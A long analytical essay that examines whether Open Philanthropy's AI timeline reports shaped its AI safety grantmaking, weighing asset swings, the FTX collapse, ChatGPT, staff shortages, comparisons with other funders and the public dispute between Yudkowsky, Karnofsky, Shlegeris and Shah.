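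In the short run the collapse held back Open Philanthropy's own grants. Over a longer period it was a reason to spend more on AI. Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to give away tens of billions of dollars eventually, and without it the estimate of all future money for reducing catastrophic risks fell by more than half. Where they lack clear data, staff assume that returns to funding are logarithmic, which means that

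value of the next dollar = k / total funding

where k is a constant for the field. If total funding halves, the next dollar does twice as much good. That explains why the bar rose, since a project that had been worth funding in a rich field now had to compete with better ones. It also gave Tuna and Moskovitz a reason to move money from global health, which had not lost a major funder, to catastrophic risks.

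The Future Fund probably raised Open Philanthropy's spending too, while it lasted. Open Philanthropy helped to buy Wytham Abbey, an events venue in Oxford, when FTX's promises made money look plentiful and lowered Open Philanthropy's bar for grants. After FTX collapsed, the grant would no longer have met that bar, and staff asked the owner to sell. The grant was for community building, but it came out of the same longtermist budget as AI research. The AI total for 2022 may therefore be inflated, in which case part of the fall in 2023 was a return to normal.

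### The donors' assets

The money available to Open Philanthropy fell by about half during 2022. By March 2024 it had recovered to about 25% below its level at the end of 2021. Much of the swing came from changes in Meta's share price, though Moskovitz was gradually moving his money into other investments.

Open Philanthropy reasons that a smaller fortune should cut its global health grants more than its AI grants, because its health grants cluster just above its funding bar, while its grants on catastrophic risks range from far below the bar to far above it. For example, if the bar rose from 10 units of good per dollar to 12, five health grants worth 10 or 11 units each would all fall below it, but the decisions on five AI grants worth 3, 6, 15, 25 and 40 units would not change.

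The health budget changed as this explanation predicts. Partway through 2022, Open Philanthropy cut its tentative plan for giving to GiveWell's charities from $500 million to $350 million, and it later cut the figure to $100 million a year. AI's share of giving fell in both 2022 and 2023, although these cuts should have raised it, so something other than the donors' wealth must have been holding AI grants down.

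The recovery shows how much asset prices can matter compared with a forecast. Karnofsky's figures from January 2023 imply a longtermist pot of about $4 billion, which would have allowed spending of about $320 million a year over 20 years. If the pot then grew by half, as the donors' total assets did, the same 20-year plan would allow $480 million a year. Without the recovery, the funder would have had to shorten its horizon from 20 years to 11 to spend that much each year.

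In 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from some sub-causes, only some of which concerned AI. The withdrawal affected at most about $33 million a year across all causes. Moskovitz explained that each cause also takes up the donors' energy and exposes them to criticism, and that he had a limited capacity for both. Open Philanthropy's staff then had to apply a stricter standard to any grant that might take up much of the donors' attention. This reduced AI spending slightly, for reasons unrelated to when transformative AI might arrive. In October 2025 Good Ventures became open to a wider range of right-of-centre projects on AI policy.

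### ChatGPT and public attention

Within a year of ChatGPT's release, governments had taken up AI risk. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models, more than twice Open Philanthropy's recorded AI grants for that year. The US National Science Foundation set aside $20 million for safety research over 2023 and 2024, a quarter of it from Open Philanthropy. Britain held an international summit on AI safety, and the White House issued an executive order on AI. AI companies put up money too. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced a $10 million safety fund in October 2023, and OpenAI announced another $10 million in grants that December.

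Open Philanthropy looks for problems that are important, neglected and tractable, and ChatGPT affected its view of all three. In the organisation's annual review, published in March 2024, Berger wrote that AI risk now got far more attention but still little philanthropic money from anyone else. Governments were passing laws and founding safety institutes, so progress looked more feasible. On importance, he wrote that some colleagues had already expected such breakthroughs, but the continued rapid advances had led him personally to expect more transformative outcomes. Berger had been joint chief executive since 2021, and colleagues had been writing and circulating the reports throughout that time. New AI systems still changed his mind, which suggests the reports had not fully persuaded him.

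By the end of 2022, Open Philanthropy's staff had begun to review how Tuna and Moskovitz should divide their money between global health and catastrophic risks. They weighed the fall in assets, the loss of the Future Fund and the new interest in AI. They decided to keep the higher bar for catastrophic risks but try to roughly double spending on them over the next few years, if they could find enough good grants. They thought this was feasible because the supply of projects above the bar had been growing by about 50% a year. In the same review, Open Philanthropy mentions Davidson's takeoff work only in a list of staff publications at the end.

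### Why dates cannot isolate the takeoff report

ChatGPT and the takeoff report both argue for more spending on AI. A simple model of yearly AI grants shows why their dates cannot separate their effects:

AI grants = usual level + C × (ChatGPT is out) + T × (takeoff report is out)

C is the extra money that ChatGPT brings in each year, and T is the extra money from the report. Each bracket is 0 through 2022, except in the last month of that year for ChatGPT, and 1 from 2023 on. We can therefore estimate only the sum, C + T, from the data. If grants rose by $100 million, any split of that amount would fit perfectly, from C = 100 and T = 0 to C = 0 and T = 100.

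Recorded grants fell by about $26 million in 2023, on the lower count. That change also reflects the end of the Future Fund, the two-month pause and the higher bar, so T could be large even though the total fell.

Monthly figures would not help much, because staff who approved a grant in the summer of 2023 could have thought of it after reading the report, after trying ChatGPT, or before either.

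Colleagues could see Davidson's basic model from December 2021, so for most of 2022 they had its argument about takeoff before ChatGPT was released. That period gives a better test of whether the model affected funding. AI's share of Open Philanthropy's giving fell in 2022, which counts against a large early effect. But the test is weaker than it looks, because the donors' assets also halved that year and the Future Fund began offering money for many of the same projects.

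Davidson's report and ChatGPT may not be separate causes. The report's main scenario put the investors' "wake-up" in about 2034. ChatGPT was a good reason to move that date a decade earlier, and a reader who did so would get an earlier arrival date for advanced AI from the model. That reader's extra urgency came from the report and ChatGPT together and can't be divided between them.

### Too few people to make the grants

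Between 2019 and 2022, the amount Open Philanthropy gave in grants on catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold, while the number of staff working on them only doubled. Berger later wrote that the organisation had hired too slowly to take advantage of the opportunities that followed the surge of interest in AI.

The shortage was worst in technical safety research. In a 2023 comment on the post *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Cotra wrote that she was the only person at Open Philanthropy who mainly funded technical projects, and that she had no team. She had started making grants in November 2022 and spent her first few months working full-time on applicants who had lost FTX money, mostly academics. After that, she spent much of her time renewing existing grants and assessing projects that advisers had referred to her. She held off on inviting open applications because she could not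 have kept up with them. New research organisations were especially hard to fund because each raised strategic questions that no senior colleague had had time to settle.

So the person who wrote the first forecast was running the technical grants after her own median date had moved ten years earlier. If a belief in earlier AI could have raised spending by itself, it should have done so then, but technical grants fell by almost a third in 2023.

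A rough rule helps to explain this:

grants made = the smallest of (money on offer, what staff can assess, good projects)

A forecast raises the money on offer, but the grant total won't rise if staff can't assess more grants. A funder convinced by a forecast would therefore hire before it spent more. In late 2023, Open Philanthropy announced a joint hiring round for its work on catastrophic risks, and by the following March it expected to make 10 to 15 hires. A funder persuaded by the takeoff report would do this, but so would any funder with too few staff and many applicants who had just lost their backer.

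Peter Favaloro, who had helped build the spending model for global health, took over the technical portfolio in late 2024, after Cotra moved to tracking AI progress and a search for a senior outside hire failed. Favaloro agreed with a critic that technical grantmaking had been "too bottlenecked" by a lack of grantmakers, partly because people with technical skills were hard to hire. But he added that when staff looked for what they were missing, they were surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund. If he was right, more staff would not have raised total funding much in 2023 unless someone also helped create projects.

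The technical grants made in 2022 are another reason not to blame everything on staffing. Daniel Dewey, who had worked on AI grants since the early years, had left by May 2021, and Open Philanthropy seems to have had no full-time specialist in technical safety for the next year and a half. Yet technical grants reached their peak for the period in 2022. Finding and checking hundreds of new applicants takes much more time per dollar than making a few large grants to familiar organisations, and the higher bar of 2023 called for more of that work.

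The shortage eased in 2025. Favaloro's new team opened a call for proposals, and Berger hoped to give at least $40 million through it within a few months. According to Coefficient Giving, staff also simplified the approval process for the call. The team made over 200 technical grants that year, too many for a single grantmaker to handle, at an average of less than $800,000 each.

Coefficient Giving also had a scientific reason for the expansion. More capable AI systems had made it easier to test safety ideas by experiment, so the field lacked money and people more than useful lines of research. That reason depends on what AI could already do in early 2025, so it would hold even for someone who thought transformative AI was 30 years away.

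### New money in 2025 and 2026

Tuna told Stanford University's centre on philanthropy (Stanford PACS, 2026) that Coefficient Giving had been able to serve more donors as she and Moskovitz neared their planned rate of giving. According to Coefficient Giving, Good Ventures was also eager to speed up its own giving by March 2026.

Other large funders were entering the field at the same time. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, made no AI safety grants in 2025, but by one estimate it will give about $250 million to AI safety in 2026. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to give about $100 million, up from roughly $30 million in 2025.

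Much more money could follow if Anthropic and OpenAI go public, since their founders and employees would then have fortunes they could give away. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, quotes an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the two listings would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors gave away 10% of that a year, they would give $37 billion, and 1% of that would be $370 million, slightly more than Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in all of 2025. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) also forecasts tens of billions of dollars for the causes that effective altruists favour.

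Funders can change their spending now if they expect others to give more later. The formula that raised the value of a dollar when the Future Fund disappeared lowers the value of a future dollar when more funding is expected. If total funding for AI safety is about to double, a dollar saved for later will do half as much good, so a funder with savings should spend more of them now. For this reason alone, Coefficient Giving could have planned to nearly triple its AI commitments in 2026 without changing the AI timeline it had in 2024.

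Open Philanthropy has made this kind of bet before. It predicted, "very wrongly" in its own words, that the Future Fund would give tens of billions. The new fortunes belong to many people instead of one, so a single fraud could not wipe them out, but most of them depend on the share prices of two AI companies. Berger told Smith that he had "basically no idea" how much money would come.

### Did other funders grow in step?

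If the four reports drove Open Philanthropy's spending, that spending should have grown faster than that of funders with no forecasting programme. The obvious comparison is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Two others are Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors and runs its own funds, and Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Wendy Schmidt and former Google head Eric Schmidt. The figures below are rough, and most of those for 2026 are estimates or targets.

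| Funder | 2023 | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | $46 million | $351 million (wider definition) | Over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | No figure | Over $60 million | About $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $30 million | About $35 million, all causes | $20–40 million, all causes |
| Macroscopic Ventures | No figure | About $30 million | About $100 million |
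| Schmidt Sciences | No figure | About $10 million | About $20 million |
| Manifund | No figure | About $6 million | About $6 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | No grants | No grants | About $250 million |

Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $23 million to AI safety from 2019 through 2022, an average of less than $6 million a year. In 2023, just after ChatGPT's release and the FTX collapse, it gave $30 million, while Open Philanthropy's AI grants fell by about a third.

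Differences in staffing probably explain part of the contrast. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks outsiders to recommend grants instead of keeping a large staff of grantmakers. Twelve people recommended grants for its 2025 round, which came to $34.92 million according to the fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). A funder set up like that can raise its spending in a single year. The comparison therefore supports the view that a shortage of grantmakers held Open Philanthropy back, and it is not evidence that Open Philanthropy's in-house forecasts put it ahead.

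By 2025 the pattern had reversed. Tallinn's fund gave about $29 million to AI out of $34.33 million in total, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), so its AI grants were about level with 2023. Coefficient Giving's AI commitments doubled that year, and so did the money directed by Longview, which, like Tallinn's fund, had no forecasts.

Giving by the other funders as a group appears to be growing faster than Coefficient Giving's in 2026. The five with figures for both years, excluding Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation, gave about $141 million in 2025 and expect to give about $506 million in 2026, a 3.6-fold rise. Coefficient Giving expects a rise of at least 2.8-fold. But without Longview, the other four go from $81 million to $156 million, less than double. The comparison is weak evidence because it depends on Longview, whose estimate comes from doubling what it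 had reported by the middle of the year.

The comparison would be weak even with better figures. These funders all saw ChatGPT at the same time, and most draw on fortunes made in technology, so the same news and markets affected them all. A handful of donors also provide nearly all the money, and one person's decision can double a fund.

The funders used as controls are not independent of Open Philanthropy either. Some of Longview's money seems to have come from Open Philanthropy, which also supplied about 40% of the 2022 income of the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker that funds individual researchers. A rise in Open Philanthropy's giving can therefore also appear as growth at these funders.

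Anyone could read Cotra's and Davidson's drafts, and people who advise donors on AI risk were among the most likely to read them. If the forecasts persuaded these advisers too, the reports would have raised other funders' spending along with Open Philanthropy's, and comparing the two would wrongly suggest that the reports had no effect.

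## What have the funder and the authors said about the reports' influence?

Several people who wrote the reports or approved grants at the time have since said how much the forecasts mattered, in statements dating from February 2021 to September 2026. Over that period, Cotra's median of 2050 went from earlier than most people expected to later than most informed guesses. People defending the funder therefore had a reason to cite the forecast in 2021 and to play it down in 2025.

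### Claims made while the reports were new

Less than five months after posting her draft, Cotra told Kokotajlo that moving the median from 2050 to 2032 "would make a difference to Open Phil's prioritization". The change was hypothetical, and none of the four reports brought the date forward by 18 years. The takeoff report came closest, with a median ten years earlier than her framework's. In two podcast interviews that year, she said that timelines mattered to how the funder divided its money. She did not name a grant or budget that her report had changed.

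In the same answer to Kokotajlo, Cotra said a good write-up can often settle disagreements that arise because one person knows more facts or has modelled something in more detail. But she thought most of the large, lasting disputes about timelines came from how much weight people gave to debatable considerations, and that changing someone's mind about those often takes many hours of conversation. If she was right, a 200-page report would do little to change the mind of a stranger with settled views. It would have much more effect on a colleague who could argue with its author for months, such as her manager, Karnofsky, who ran the AI grantmaking.

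In 2021 Karnofsky wrote on his blog, Cold Takes, that he had based his odds for transformative AI on a number of technical reports, many of them from Open Philanthropy. But the reports cannot be the source of his estimate of at least a 10% chance by 2036, because he had published the same estimate in 2016. They could be the source of his estimates of 50% by 2060 and two thirds by 2100, for which he had published no earlier figures. Those later dates matter less to a funder who is mainly worried about the next 15 years. He was also writing to convince the public, and technical reports are better support for a public argument than conversations with three friends.

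### Cotra on how the grants were made

Cotra gave a fuller account in a later interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in 2025 while she still worked for the funder. She had been there for more than six years before she made a grant. Then, after FTX collapsed, she made about 50 in roughly six weeks.

She had avoided the technical grants partly because of how her colleagues chose them. She thought most decisions between 2015 and 2022 were based on rules of thumb, such as whether the applicant was a good researcher who cared about AI safety. She found that reasonable but wanted an argument for why a line of research would solve a particular problem. Such rules apply equally whether transformative AI arrives in 2035 or 2060, so if she is right, the forecasts had almost no part in choosing between technical applicants. She was not on the team in those years, but she followed its work and later took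 over its portfolio. Her account does not cover governance grants or the decision about how much money AI should get.

She did describe a way the reports could have influenced those larger decisions. Karnofsky had "a lot of drive and demand" for working out timelines, takeoff speeds and the ways AI might take over, and he argued with her about the substance. She thought that under different leadership Open Philanthropy would probably have paid an outside group, such as the Future of Humanity Institute or Forethought, to do this work. So the reports existed largely because Karnofsky wanted to understand the question in depth, and he also decided how to act on the answer.

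After Karnofsky left, Cotra no longer had a way to make arguments that affected the whole organisation. The remaining leaders knew less about AI and had other priorities. Her closest claim to personal influence was that she had been an adviser to the organisation's centre "in many ways over the previous six years". Davidson's takeoff report made the strongest case for faster spending, but Karnofsky, its most interested reader, left 15 months after Davidson shared the draft, a shorter time than for any of the other reports.

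Cotra's own grants are the clearest case of a forecaster's questions directing money. From late 2023 she put about $25 million into harder tests of what AI agents can do, and another $2–3 million into other evidence of AI's effects on the world. She wanted early warning of whether agents were about to become very capable, the kind of evidence her forecasts had lacked. She accepted that a sceptic could argue that she might have funded twice as much, across ten areas, with far less effort. Cotra had written one of the reports, but she affected the mix of grants as a grantmaker, and her programme may have slowed the growth of total funding.

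Cotra was much harsher in *I'm never satisfied*, an essay she published in 2026 after leaving. She had been "a significant driver of culture and thought" in an AI team of about 45 people, yet the first draft of her goodbye message, which she did not send, called her time there a failure to add value for "years and years". She listed timelines forecasting among the projects she had taken up with enthusiasm and then lost faith in. People rarely invent such criticism of themselves, but she also described her despair as a cycle that returns every year or so whatever she is working on, and it had returned in her next job. The essay is therefore poor evidence of whether her report influenced funding, though it is good evidence of her state of mind.

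### Yudkowsky's accusation

The most detailed discussion began on 20 December 2025, when Yudkowsky published *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He had been telling people in private that Open Philanthropy and much of effective altruism had held two bad beliefs before ChatGPT, that the median date for AGI was at least 30 years away and that the chance of AI ruining humanity was 10% or less. He thought these beliefs had been "in effective control" of the funding. His examples were Cotra's report and Carlsmith's report, which put the risk from power-seeking AI at about 5%. He asked insiders to prove him wrong before he repeated the charge in public.

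He also said that proof would have to show that people with shorter timelines or higher estimates of risk had controlled substantial sums before ChatGPT, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind such views. He would not accept staff's freedom to disagree openly as proof, or public statements that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. He compared these statements to a passenger in an expensive suit on a sinking ship who announces a 10% chance that it will go down within a week, just as others start heading for the lifeboats.

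His main evidence was his recollection that Open Philanthropy staff had told him the views of Cotra and Carlsmith were representative, and that his institute, MIRI, should expect funding decisions to rest on roughly those views. He gave no date or names, and nobody else in the exchange reported first-hand that the reports had served as a test for applicants. MIRI, which he founded, had also received much less than it hoped for, though timelines may not have been the reason. Another commenter recalled that, according to Open Philanthropy's own write-up of a MIRI grant, it had considered amounts from $0.5 million to $1.5 million and chosen the lowest because of the signal a larger grant would send.

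### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky answered that a good forecast and a good decision are different things. He compared himself to a trader who puts much more work into deciding whether to buy a share and how to hedge the risk than into forecasting the full range of prices it might reach. He said a chance of 10% to 50% by 2036 "felt like plenty to motivate urgent action" and was already a large bet compared with what most people believed. Between 2016 and 2022, he had spent significant time asking what the funder should do if it had ten, five or three years left, and whether it was already making the best grants for each case.

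If any probability between 10% and 50% led to the same actions, Cotra's 15% could not have changed them. That does not mean her report was a waste of money. Suppose a funder spends $80 million a year on AI and sees a one-in-ten chance that a careful study will cut its estimate to 1%. It would then move half the money to causes where each dollar does twice as much good. With these invented numbers, the study is worth

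0.1 × $40 million × (2 − 1) = $4 million a year

which would pay for several analysts, although nine times out of ten they would change nothing.

One part of the reply, Karnofsky's memory of planning for three years, fits poorly with the written record. When he set the new funding bar in January 2023, his published budget method spread the longtermist money over 20 to 50 years, and he published no separate plan for a ten-year or five-year case. He may have made sure that the best short-timeline grants had money while planning the rest of the budget over decades, but no public document supports his memory.

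He also argued that following the people with the shortest timelines would often have done harm. He said many of them wanted more money for alignment research and less for policy, and some wanted the funder to treat dollars granted as a number to maximise. He would not want more of that attitude even if transformative AI were a year away. Berger, who had taken over as chief executive, had conceded part of what the critics wanted nine months earlier, when he wrote that technical safety spending had been too slow and should have grown sooner. Berger was looking back mainly at 2024, after Karnofsky's time, so his view does not flatly contradict Karnofsky's.

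Karnofsky did not claim that his timelines had been right. He now puts the chance of transformative AI by about 2031 above 50%, and he said Kokotajlo had been more correct in an argument years earlier. He also endorsed another commenter's reminder that he had published his own range for the risk in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT. He said the top of that range was higher than the roughly 50% he would give today. This is fairly good evidence against the second half of Yudkowsky's charge, because the person overseeing the AI grants clearly did not think the chance of ruin was 10% or less. Yudkowsky replied that such an estimate was also an unhelpful thing to say on a sinking ship, especially if "takeover" could include good outcomes.

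### Shlegeris and the early scenarios

Buck Shlegeris, who ran Redwood Research, told Yudkowsky that the money had gone where Yudkowsky wanted it. He said many Open Philanthropy staff had median AI timelines under 30 years and put the risk from AI above 10%. Many also thought early, dangerous scenarios were the easiest to influence, so they gave those scenarios extra attention. His impression was that staff had aimed most of the AI safety funding at such scenarios. He wrote that Open Philanthropy's grants would have been very different if it had simply done whatever was best assuming late and fairly safe AI.

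This is the leverage argument again, and if staff followed it, we can infer little about where the money went from their median forecast. The argument answers Yudkowsky's charge well, but it also implies that the four reports had little influence on funding. The only document Shlegeris cited was Karnofsky's 2016 post, so on his account the funder had been planning for early AI for four years when Cotra posted her draft.

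Shlegeris's account is also more generous than Cotra's. A funder that backs good researchers who care about safety may end up paying for work that suits early scenarios without exactly aiming at them. Shlegeris admitted he had given evidence for only some of his claims. He led an organisation that had been a major grantee since 2021, so he had a reason to think the funder chose well, and he knew its staff far better than Yudkowsky did.

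Yudkowsky did not dispute where the money had gone. He replied that its effect depended on what would have happened without Open Philanthropy, and he suspected the field would have been better off. He said that when a funder tells researchers that AI is probably far away and probably survivable, but that it will pay for some papers just in case, the papers tend to do more harm than good. Shlegeris asked whether this meant his own claims had no bearing on the question, since Yudkowsky had asked which beliefs controlled the money and was now talking about whether the money had helped. He also said Yudkowsky had a poor picture of the staff.

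Yudkowsky then said that because researchers know "where their bread is buttered", a funder can get the answers it wants without asking for them. His example was a forecasting exercise in which superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, gave what he remembered as a 1% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Another commenter checked the report on the exercise and found that the superforecasters had given at least 5%.

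The same commenter had a better objection. If the superforecasters had been leaning towards the funder's opinion, their figures would have been far higher. Cotra's 2020 report had predicted training runs costing $1 billion by 2025, but in 2022 the superforecasters expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. Yudkowsky countered that Open Philanthropy wanted a particular kind of disagreement. He said that all the prize money in its essay contest for challenges to its views on AI went to critics arguing for longer timelines or lower risk. But in one of the few shifts by anyone in the exchange, he accepted that he should move somewhat towards thinking that the superforecasters had been honest and simply bad at predicting AI.

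### Shah on the technical grants

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed with half of the accusation. He wrote that if one had to assign beliefs to Open Philanthropy as a whole around 2020, they would be a median AI timeline of about 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin. He had seen some evidence that was not public. He did not think these beliefs had made much difference to technical research grants, because almost everyone prefers to focus on the scenarios they can influence most.

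Shah expected Yudkowsky to say that researchers would have changed their views to please the funder, so he described an experience at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Open Philanthropy supported. He once asked someone from the funder for their view on some question, and they refused to give it because they did not want grantees to copy the funder's opinions. Shah found this frustrating and argued about it. One conversation cannot show how all the funder's staff behaved, and Shah's account seems to conflict with Yudkowsky's memory of staff telling him which reports to address. Both could be true if staff were more guarded with a grantee's researchers than with a well-known critic, or if the conversations took place years apart.

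Shah also answered a suspicion that nobody had yet raised, that Open Philanthropy had held back Davidson's takeoff report until ChatGPT made short timelines respectable. He argued that the organisation would have had to notice the shift in opinion, change its strategy, polish the report and get it past its communications staff within two months. He thought that was far too fast for the slow bureaucracy Yudkowsky had described.

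Shah limited his claim to technical research. He said he did not know whether the funder had been unwilling to pay for work that spread alarm about AI, although he remembered few such projects being ready for funding in 2020. A 2050 median could have mattered most for this kind of work. A laboratory studying current systems is useful under many forecasts, but a campaign to warn the public that AI may soon kill everyone is much harder to justify to a funder who thinks the danger is probably decades away and probably avoidable.

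### Were the funder's advisers ahead of its report?

Readers gave different evidence in comments on the forum copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*. MacAskill remembered a "timelines scare" in 2017, when a couple of leading safety researchers argued that AGI might be five years away. He said many others, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy, then expected AGI in 10 to 20 years, and his impression was that people around the funder generally expected it sooner than Cotra's report forecast.

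If MacAskill is right, Cotra's report, with its 2050 median, gave a later date than many of the people it was meant to inform expected. A funder that set its pace of spending by the report should then have slowed down or held steady after 2020, but Open Philanthropy's AI grants rose. This is evidence against Yudkowsky's claim that Cotra's estimate guided the funder, but it is not conclusive, because the funder's total giving also rose.

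In 2017 the philosopher Toby Ord, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, asked staff there to draw their probability curves for AGI without seeing one another's. The eight median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three times), 2035, 2054 and 2079, so the middle value was 2034. These curves are better evidence than people's memories because Ord collected them long before anyone was arguing about who had been right. But they are evidence about researchers in Oxford, who did not control Open Philanthropy's money.

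Owen Cotton-Barratt, another researcher from the Oxford group, remembered the reports as earnest attempts to work out the truth in public, and thought it only slightly awkward that the authors worked for a large funder. Yudkowsky agreed that the authors were earnest but said they had still ended up with "ultimately self-serving" beliefs. He said it is very hard to stop one's timelines from drifting towards what funders and friends like to hear, and that the authors had not treated this as a hard problem.

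On this theory, the money influenced the forecast, which would make the reports an unconscious after-the-fact rationale. Cotra's case gives the theory mixed support. She gave more weight to short horizons after colleagues commented on her draft, which is the sort of pressure Yudkowsky means. But the pressure moved her dates earlier, while he was accusing the funder of setting dates too late.

Yudkowsky also said that his 2021 critique of biological anchors, the best-known attack on the forecast, had roughly zero effect on Open Philanthropy, and that he had predicted this. If so, Open Philanthropy may have trusted the forecast too much. It may equally have made its decisions without the forecast, in which case the critique gave it no reason to change them.

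### What the people in charge of the money credit

In his review of 2024, Berger quoted Karnofsky's 2016 post and called its early view of AI, and the field-building grants that went with it, "very prescient". He did not mention the four reports, though they were a much larger piece of work on the same question. The 2016 post was an obvious choice for a chief executive looking back, since "at least 10% within 20 years" has aged better than a median of 2050.

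Tuna's account matters most for explaining total giving, because she and Moskovitz decide how much to give each year. She said in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that for most of her time in philanthropy her heart had been in global health. She was glad that colleagues worked on AI safety but did not fully share their sense of urgency. She said she changed her mind as AI progress kept accelerating, because of the accumulating evidence and her trust in the colleagues closest to it rather than "a single argument".

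This is a fairly direct denial that any one report persuaded the donor. The reports could still have influenced her funding indirectly, since the colleagues she trusted included Karnofsky, who said he had based his odds on the reports, and she described giving such people the freedom to act before she felt the urgency herself. The admission is also slightly against her interest, because a donor who began funding AI safety in 2015 could easily have claimed foresight.

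A September 2026 post on Coefficient Giving's website explained the increase to over $1 billion. The writer had led the funder's AI safety and biosecurity grants for 18 months, which matches the description of its president in the staff profile *Emily Oehlsen*. She attributed the urgency to a possible wave of new donors and to shorter AI timelines, both her own and other experts'. She said her own timelines had shortened because of AI's progress, coding agents, AI companies' revenue and her daily use of AI.

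Oehlsen credited no forecasting report. She praised three colleagues, Claire Zabel, Luke Muehlhauser and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, for prescient work, and all three are known at Open Philanthropy for running grant programmes. Her omission of the reports is only weak evidence that they did not matter, because she was writing to grantees and possible founders, not telling the history of an idea. Her list of what shortened her timelines is better evidence, because anyone could have noticed all four developments without reading Cotra or Davidson.

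She had also moved to AI from the funder's global health work in 2025, so she is a poor witness to what happened in 2021. She called her projections uncertain and thought most of the work was worth doing even if AI takes a long time. She wrote that the main limit on the programme was staff time.

One of Oehlsen's reasons resembles Cotra's thinking. In 2021 Cotra explained that she gave less weight to very early dates partly because AI was earning so little money. She reasoned that if a slightly larger training run were enough for transformative AI, the systems just below that size should already be having a visible economic effect. By that logic, rapidly growing revenue is a reason to expect transformative AI sooner, and Oehlsen used it that way. She may have learned to read revenue this way from colleagues influenced by the forecasting work, or she may just have looked at the growth rates.

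### What each speaker had to gain

Yudkowsky's accusation reversed the usual incentives. A report's author or funder normally wants people to believe it was influential. By December 2025, the funder's defenders were better off if the 2050 median had influenced nothing, while Yudkowsky's criticism depended on it having been influential.

| Speaker | Connection | The answer that would suit them | What they said |
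|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Author, and employee until late 2025 | The forecasts guided the grants | Technical grants mostly depended on judgements about people |
| Karnofsky | Ran the AI grantmaking | The exact forecast did not matter | The same, though he admitted his timelines had been too long |
| Shlegeris | Ran a major grantee | The funder aimed at the right scenarios | The same |
| Shah | Had worked at a grantee | The funder's beliefs did no harm | The same, though he agreed that its median was about 30 years |
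| Yudkowsky | Critic, and founder of a poorly funded institute | Bad forecasts controlled the money | The same |
| Tuna | Main donor | She saw the danger early | She did not fully feel the urgency for years |
| Oehlsen | Runs the AI programme | The increase responds to evidence | The same |

The answers that go against the speaker's interest deserve the most weight. Cotra had every reason to say that her report had shaped the grants, but she described a grant process in which it could hardly have done so. Shah was defending the funder, but he confirmed the beliefs that Yudkowsky had attributed to it. Both were talking about technical grants, the part of the programme they knew best, and their accounts are consistent. The organisation's median forecast was about 30 years, and the people choosing technical projects did not need it.

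The evidence on the total budget is weaker. Of the two main donors, only Tuna appears in the table, and she spoke in general terms about a change over many years. Karnofsky could say the most about how AI's share was set, but he was responding to an attack on his own record three years after the decisions he described.

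## Did the reports move other funders, researchers or governments?

Oehlsen did not credit any forecasting report for the growth in Coefficient Giving's AI spending, but the FTX Future Fund had cited three of the four reports in 2022. The fund's Nick Beckstead, who had worked on AI at Open Philanthropy years earlier, published the probabilities behind its interest in AI and named Cotra and Davidson among his sources. He also offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change his mind.

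### The Future Fund's prize

EA Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* (2022) dates the announcement to 23 September, seven weeks before FTX went bankrupt. Beckstead wrote that the fund's interest in AI rested on difficult judgement calls that outsiders had not examined enough. If the fund was wrong, finding out "would change how we allocate hundreds of millions of dollars (or more)". He gave his own probabilities, with the values at which the fund's thinking would change significantly:

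| Claim | Beckstead's probability | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | None |
| Catastrophe from loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% | 35% |

Anyone whose analysis moved a probability to a set threshold would win $500,000. The $1.5 million prize was for moving the 2043 figure or the catastrophe figure below 3% or above 75%. A panel of superforecasters would also read the leading entries, in case the fund's staff were unwilling to admit a mistake.

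Beckstead did not say how much more or less the fund would spend at each threshold. A commenter explained why only large changes were worth paying for. If a funder splits its money evenly between early and late AI and then becomes one percentage point more confident in early AI, it moves 1% of its money, and that money does about 1% more good. A ten-point change moves ten times as much money, and the gain per dollar is also ten times as large, so the change is worth about a hundred times as much.

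In the toy model of early and late scenarios, with w at 1, correcting a 20% estimate to 25% is worth about $0.7 million to a funder with $100 million. Correcting it to 10% is worth about $3.6 million, and correcting it to 45% is worth about $15 million. In the same model, moving from Karnofsky's 10% to Cotra's 15% is worth about 1% of a budget.

Several readers disputed the prize's assumption that probabilities drive spending. One pointed out that a tenfold fall in the expected cost of making AI safe would affect the value of a grant as much as a tenfold rise in the risk, and might be easier to argue for. Neither that kind of argument nor a case that another danger deserved the money more could win the prize.

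### How much did Beckstead rely on the reports?

Beckstead wrote that he was "heavily citing reports from Open Philanthropy" because he thought they were great work and he knew them well. But he said he had long believed that computers would eventually do what brains do, and that a sensible prior gives a non-trivial chance of AGI within 20 years. He cited Davidson's priors report as the best version of an argument he already accepted. He also had his own very wide range for the computation AGI would need, from what one brain uses to a few orders of magnitude less than evolution used, and noted that Cotra had reached a similar conclusion through a much more in-depth analysis.

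Beckstead's numbers do not look copied. Interpolating between the dates each author gave yields a probability by 2043 of about 31% for Cotra's 2020 forecast and about 10% for Davidson's priors report. Beckstead's 20% is about halfway between them.

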